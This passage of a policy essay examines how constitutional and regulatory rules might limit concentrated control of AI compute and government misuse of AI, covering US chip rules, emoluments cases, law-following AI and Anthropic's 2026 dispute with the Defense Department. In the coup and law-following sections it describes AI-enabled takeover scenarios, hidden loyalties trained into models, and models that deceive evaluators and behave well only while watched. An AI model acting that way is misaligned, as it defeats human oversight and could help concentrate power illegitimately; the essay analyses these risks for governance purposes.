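A claimant would have to prove the shares of AI compute, and no public register records them. Epoch AI's estimates are probably the best available, but its documentation shows that they are indirect. Its 2025 figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity Anthropic had. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI, while reported spending on cloud compute puts the ratio at 42 percent. Epoch AI offers several reasonable explanations for the gap, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, but a defense lawyer would need only one of them to challenge the estimate.

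The total is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate is roughly a third of all the compute in the country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among American officials in technology that reports a chip's location. This technology, if it works, would help a court count chips but would not show who decides what they run.

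Courts can order companies to hand over documents, under seal if necessary, so they could estimate shares of computing power better than outside researchers can. But to calculate A's share, the judge also needs figures from B, C and D, which aren't accused of anything. An amparo is poorly suited to this because it is meant to be quick and usually leaves little room for taking evidence.

Access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the result, either. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. A company would have even more reason to withhold evidence that could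 lead to a forced sale of its data centers.

### The American chip-licensing rule

The United States relies on an agency to regulate who may use large amounts of compute. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centers outside China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around existing chip controls by renting access in third countries. The rule is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require licenses and carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

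Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, shows how many of the invented country's problems the drafters dealt with:

- The rule defines "significant" compute as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them.
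- It adds data centers together if a network lets them work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its machines between buildings.
- It looks at the headquarters of a customer's ultimate parent company, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.
- It covers later changes in use, so a data center that bought its chips for other customers still needs a license before it provides that much compute to a Chinese one.

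The rule took effect three days after the agency filed it for public inspection, and the public can comment afterward. The government also doesn't have to prove much in advance. A supplier who knows that its chips will serve such customers has to apply for a license, while a claimant under the 25 percent clause would have to gather the evidence and win in court before anything changed. The rule reaches data centers around the world because the chips depend on American technology, which is leverage that few countries have.

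But this rule restricts Chinese customers and does nothing about concentration among American owners. If anything, it keeps more of the world's compute under American control. An agency can also easily withdraw a rule, and people who want a constitutional limit want to avoid that kind of reversal. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the system, and the November rule formally repealed most of it.

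### Borrowing definitions from existing law

The best reply to all these difficulties is that judges can take the missing definitions from existing law rather than invent them. Lawyers regularly argue about control and market shares, and several existing rules fit the invented country quite well.

American broadcasting rules cover an arrangement similar to L's leases. If a station owner supplies more than 15 percent of the weekly programming of another station in the same market, the regulator counts that station toward the limits of both the owner and the license holder. Counting compute the same way supports the third column of the table, in which A, B and L are all over the limit. EU merger law also recognizes that control can come from the right to use a company's assets as well as from owning them. For links between companies, American banking law treats holding 25 percent of any class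 of voting shares as control.

Under international accounting standards, a customer controls a leased asset if the contract identifies the asset and the customer gets nearly all the benefit from it and directs its use. If the supplier can freely swap the machines for others and gains by doing so, the contract is only a purchase of services. L would probably control a data center that A had built for it and couldn't reassign, but not capacity drawn from a shared pool. Companies already apply this test in their audited accounts, so those accounts would give the court some evidence. The court could take its definitions of the unit of compute and of linked data centers from the November chip rule.

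A court could therefore apply an undefined limit on compute in some cases. Washington's Supreme Court did something similar when it used the common law on restraint of trade to decide the Group Health case. A court could most easily block a new purchase that clearly took a company over 25 percent on every definition, or void a government deal that gave one company exclusive use of a site or a power supply.

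The reply is weaker where the definitions disagree. A test of ownership alone exempts L, the broadcasting rule covers it, and the result of the accounting test depends on the contract, so a judge who borrows a definition still has to decide which company the constitution was meant to restrict. The Brazilian court could have made a similar choice among price indexes and declined to. Borrowing also ties the constitutional limit to rules that a legislature or an agency can rewrite, as the Philippine Congress did when it narrowed "public utility". A court could guard against that by using the definition in force when the case began, but it would then lose the updates that made the regulator's version attractive.

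## Applying such a provision to AI deployment by companies and governments

A court applying a limit on compute must first work out who controls the machines. It can mostly skip that step when applying limits on how a government deploys AI, because a constitution binds the state directly and someone in the government ordered the deployment.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research group Forethought, makes the main argument for worrying about government use. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to occupy the parliament, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do most of this work, a head of state could openly replace these people with systems that obey. Someone at an AI company could also train a hidden loyalty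 into a model, which would still be there when an army adopted it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover while everyone else worked with weaker ones.

Events in South Korea in December 2024 show how much a constitutional limit can depend on soldiers and police being reluctant to follow orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly demands it, and within about three hours 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber and voted to do so. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. The rule needed no enabling law, but members had to get into the building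 to use it, and armed drones might have carried out an order to keep them out more readily than the soldiers and police did.

The argument is still a forecast. No army can yet do without soldiers. Courts, opposition parties and rival agencies would also have AI systems. But a leader wouldn't have to replace everyone. If AI did enough of the surveillance and paperwork, a much smaller group of loyal people could do the rest.

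### Rules that already apply

Some existing constitutional rules would restrict such a leader without any new law. In the United States, nobody may spend money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it, and courts apply this rule directly. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to order benefits for a retired welder whom a government office had misinformed, because no statute provided the money. A president therefore couldn't lawfully use Treasury funds to buy drones that Congress had declined to fund.

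The Constitution also limits appropriations "to raise and support Armies" to two years, so each new Congress has to decide whether to keep funding the army. The word "support" is imprecise, however. In 1904 Solicitor General Henry Hoyt advised that the limit doesn't cover the equipment an army uses, and in 1948 the attorney general relied on his opinion to approve open-ended funding for aircraft. As an army replaces soldiers with machines, less of its budget falls under the two-year limit.

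Limits on military command can also work without a statute. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs parliament's approval for armed operations abroad. The judges inferred this rule from several constitutional provisions, and it applied for more than ten years before parliament passed a law on the procedure. A government might argue that sending machines without soldiers isn't an armed operation. The Obama administration made a similar argument about a statute in 2011, when it told Congress that the air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger.

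The American rules on appointing officials might help too. Only a properly appointed officer may exercise significant federal authority, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing for a man whose case had been heard by an improperly appointed agency judge. Someone whose case was decided by an AI system could make the same argument. An agency could probably defeat it by having an official sign every decision, whether or not the official had read it.

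### The emoluments cases

Courts may never reach a final ruling even on a fairly clear ban. The US Constitution forbids federal officeholders to accept any "present" or "emolument" from a foreign state without the consent of Congress. A separate clause forbids the president to receive any emolument from the federal government or a US state beyond the official salary. Neither clause needs a further law to take effect. The foreign ban applies unless Congress consents, whereas the Philippine dynasty clause has no effect on candidates until the Philippine Congress passes a law.

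Donald Trump kept his hotels when he took office in January 2017, and foreign delegations stayed at the one near the White House. Three groups sued:

- A watchdog group and several hotel and restaurant owners lost in New York in December 2017 because the judge thought they had no standing. An appeals court revived their case in September 2019.
- Maryland and the District of Columbia persuaded a judge in 2018 that "emolument" covers any profit, gain or advantage. Three appeals judges threw the case out in 2019, and the full appeals court revived it by 9 votes to 6 in May 2020.
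- Members of Congress, 215 of them, lost in February 2020 because individual legislators cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole.

Trump left office on January 20, 2021. Five days later the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court rulings in the two remaining cases and told the lower courts to dismiss them as moot. Four years of litigation produced no final decision on what an emolument is or who may sue over one.

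The spending rule had a similar history. When President Trump moved military money to a border wall in 2019, the Supreme Court let the work continue because the groups suing probably had no right to bring their claim. President Biden stopped construction in 2021, and the justices never decided whether the spending was legal.

A ban on using AI to keep a president in power would raise the same standing problem, since the harm would fall on everyone. Drafters could grant standing in the clause itself, as Brazil does for any party with a seat in Congress. They would also need a court that rules within months, because the case would not become moot if the president succeeded in staying in office.

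### AI that refuses illegal orders

Another approach is to build the limit into the AI system, so that nobody has to sue. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, should refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for tell them to. They define an agent as a system that does computer work as competently as a human expert. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal only to its boss and obeys the law only when breaking it might get the boss into trouble.

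Many existing checks on officials rely on fear of punishment. Officials who break the law can go to prison or be sued, but neither threat deters a software agent. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will usually pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner's constitutional right would be just as clear, but there would be nobody to sue, because the civil rights law allows suits only against a "person", the state is immune, and the medical staff were deceived.

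They propose barring AI agents from sensitive government roles unless someone has shown that the agents reliably follow the law, much as existing rules bar many convicted criminals. Courts could void orders from a lawless system, and the government could run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents. They are skeptical of a complete ban on government AI, though it would be simpler, because citizens would lose better services, regulators may need AI to check other AI, and foreign competitors might not show the same restraint.

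Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make AI systems keep obeying the law. Models have deceived people and concealed their reasoning in tests, so a system might obey the law during an evaluation and stop once oversight weakens. A model with the kind of hidden loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors describe would behave this way. There is also a political difficulty, because a president who wants henchmen will not choose law-following systems voluntarily. Congress would have to pass an enabling law to require them.

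### What a vague clause would give it to follow

A law-following system that uses its own judgment to decide what the law is may reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and his co-authors find it more appealing to have the system predict how a court would rule, assuming no one bribes the judges or hides evidence. They concede that this works badly for the many rules on the executive branch that are unlikely ever to come before a court.

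A system that predicts courts can do little with a clause that courts won't apply. The table gives some examples.

| Provision | Order given to the system | What the system could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| US two-term limit | Certify a twice-elected president as the winner of a third election | The text |
| US appropriations clause | Pay for weapons that Congress declined to fund | The text and the spending laws |
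| US foreign emoluments clause | Accept a foreign ministry's booking at the president's hotel | Vacated rulings and government lawyers' opinions |
| Philippine dynasty clause | Register a governor's daughter as a candidate for mayor | Rulings that leave the definition to Congress |
| An invented ban on "excessive control" of AI | Move every ministry onto one company's model | Nothing |

In the last two cases the system would have to carry out the order. Vague words don't always cause this problem. "Due process" is at least as vague as "excessive control", but a system could consult more than a century of court decisions about it. A new clause has no such record, and it will not get one if judges wait for the legislature to act.

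Law-following AI could help most where a rule is clear but nobody can bring a case. If the system that releases federal payments refused to pay without an appropriation, it wouldn't matter that the groups opposing the border wall had no right to sue. But the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. The 1904 and 1948 opinions on army funding show how far these can stretch a text. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress may require government systems to disregard such interpretations.

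If the systems followed judges instead, a single district judge could change how every government AI agent behaved at once. One proposal is to use a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. The danger is greatest when the clause is vague, because whoever interprets it decides almost everything. A ban on concentrated control could then give one office a great deal of control over the government's AI.

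### Contracts, access and release

Most constitutional provisions don't bind companies, so a company's decision is easiest to challenge when it involves the government. An exclusive government contract looks like the grants that Texas courts refused to enforce. But a ministry that buys from one supplier doesn't stop the others from selling elsewhere, so a court might well decide that the contract doesn't create a monopoly.

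In the closest American example, ordinary contracting law was enough to halt work under a contract awarded to a single company. In 2019 the Defense Department awarded Microsoft a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon, the losing bidder, sued, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The department canceled the contract in 2021 and later shared the business among four companies. Amazon had a specific injury, and the judge had detailed rules for evaluating bids.

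Refusing access is harder to challenge, because American companies can generally choose their customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court was wary of using antitrust law to make even a dominant telephone company share its network, because forced sharing can discourage investment and requires judges to set the terms of trade. A constitutional clause could impose a duty to serve everyone on equal terms, as older law did for railroads. But an AI developer has better reasons than a railroad to turn some customers away, because some want help with fraud or weapons. The clause would therefore need exceptions, and a company could use a broad one to exclude a rival.

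Developers also decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that others need to run the model on their own machines. A duty to publish would spread control widely, but nobody could recall the weights if the model turned out to be dangerous. Developers could instead be required to get permission first, which would allow a safety check but might leave the best models with the few companies that could pass it.

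A permission rule would also raise a free-speech claim. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held by two votes to one that encryption source code was speech and that the government could not require a license before its author published it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A court might not extend the panel's reasoning to model weights, because programmers read source code to understand it, but nobody can understand much by reading a file of weights.

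### Free speech as a defense for developers

The leading modern case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms remove or rank users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that a platform which selects and arranges other people's posts is making expressive choices, as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

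A developer could say the same about training, since someone decides which requests a model refuses and how it discusses abortion or Taiwan. If a state restricted a dominant developer to make AI answers more politically diverse, the company would cite *Moody*. Italy's Constitutional Court treated securing diversity on national television as parliament's duty, whereas the US Supreme Court treated a state's wish to rebalance speech as an illegitimate reason for a law.

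*Moody* is less helpful to developers where no person made the choice. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether a platform still expresses anything when it hands decisions about hateful content to an AI tool. In the Character.AI case, Judge Anne Conway relied on that question in May 2025 and said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She let the company raise its users' right to receive information, so the question was still open when the parties settled. Developers have a stronger position when a person uses AI to say something. In October 2024, after a man who makes parody videos sued, a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against deceptive AI-made election content.

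Free speech is a much weaker defense against limits on size. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to a news agency that let its members keep competitors out, and held that the freedom to publish doesn't include stopping others from publishing. In 1978 it upheld a rule against owning both a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same town. A limit is therefore more likely to survive in the United States if it regulates what a company owns or whom it excludes, rather than the content of its models.

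### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 an AI developer used constitutional rights against the state. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a largely undisputed account of the facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024 under contract terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms and couldn't see directly how the Defense Department used the model.

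In late 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for access to Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening to declare the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

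Anthropic refused. On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The department then made formal findings under two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The government's first argument was about who should make military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. This is a serious point because commanders answer to elected officials, while a supplier that decides which lawful missions its software may serve does not. The department also said it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models, and cited the company's increasingly hostile conduct in the press. At a July hearing, the government's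 lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. In court it said the sanctions were punishment for making these arguments publicly. According to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, to win on that claim the company had to show that protected expression was a substantial or motivating factor behind the harm it suffered.

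On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and most of its administrative law claims, but rejected its claim that the government had violated the separation of powers. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model and had backed away from a claim that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude. It had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before declaring it a danger, and kept negotiating with the company afterward. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

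On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges held, by two votes to one, that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk in the continued use of Claude. The majority thought that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job and found no constitutional violation, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

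Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority in the appeals ruling relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on. Unless the full court steps in, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems under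 the second statute.

Unlike the emoluments claimants, Anthropic had plainly lost business, had rights that needed no enabling law, and got a final judgment from the trial court in less than six months. But those rights only protect a supplier from punishment. They don't determine whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance, and the department can buy from a company that doesn't forbid that use. An AI model that follows the law wouldn't have resolved the dispute either, because the two sides disagreed about uses that might be legal. A constitutional rule against AI surveillance of citizens would have taken the decision away from both the department and its supplier.

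### The White House accord

On September 29, four days after the appeals ruling, Anthropic returned to the White House and joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) in signing safety commitments with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

The accord's four layers are internal controls on frontier models, internal audits, outside audits and oversight by each company's board. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in early December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Unlike the Philippine dynasty clause, the accord names the companies it covers and now has deadlines.

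But the accord is voluntary. Duball's report on it is headlined *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and customers or rivals cannot sue to enforce a moral obligation. If a company advertised an audit that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission might accuse it of deceiving consumers, and shareholders might sue if it had misled them. Those claims would punish a false statement, so a company could avoid them by openly withdrawing from the accord.

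Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from accreditation rules, but the concern is reasonable when companies hire the people who check them.

The White House has the most practical leverage, because it can offer or withhold federal business. It could use that leverage to make a company keep its promises, but it could also apply it selectively, as Philippine regulators did with their own powers against Rappler.

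The four layers do not limit a company's market share or the government's own use of AI. If auditing became a legal requirement, the cost would burden small developers more than the six that signed. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation. The White House would probably need a statute from Congress to add penalties that a court could impose.
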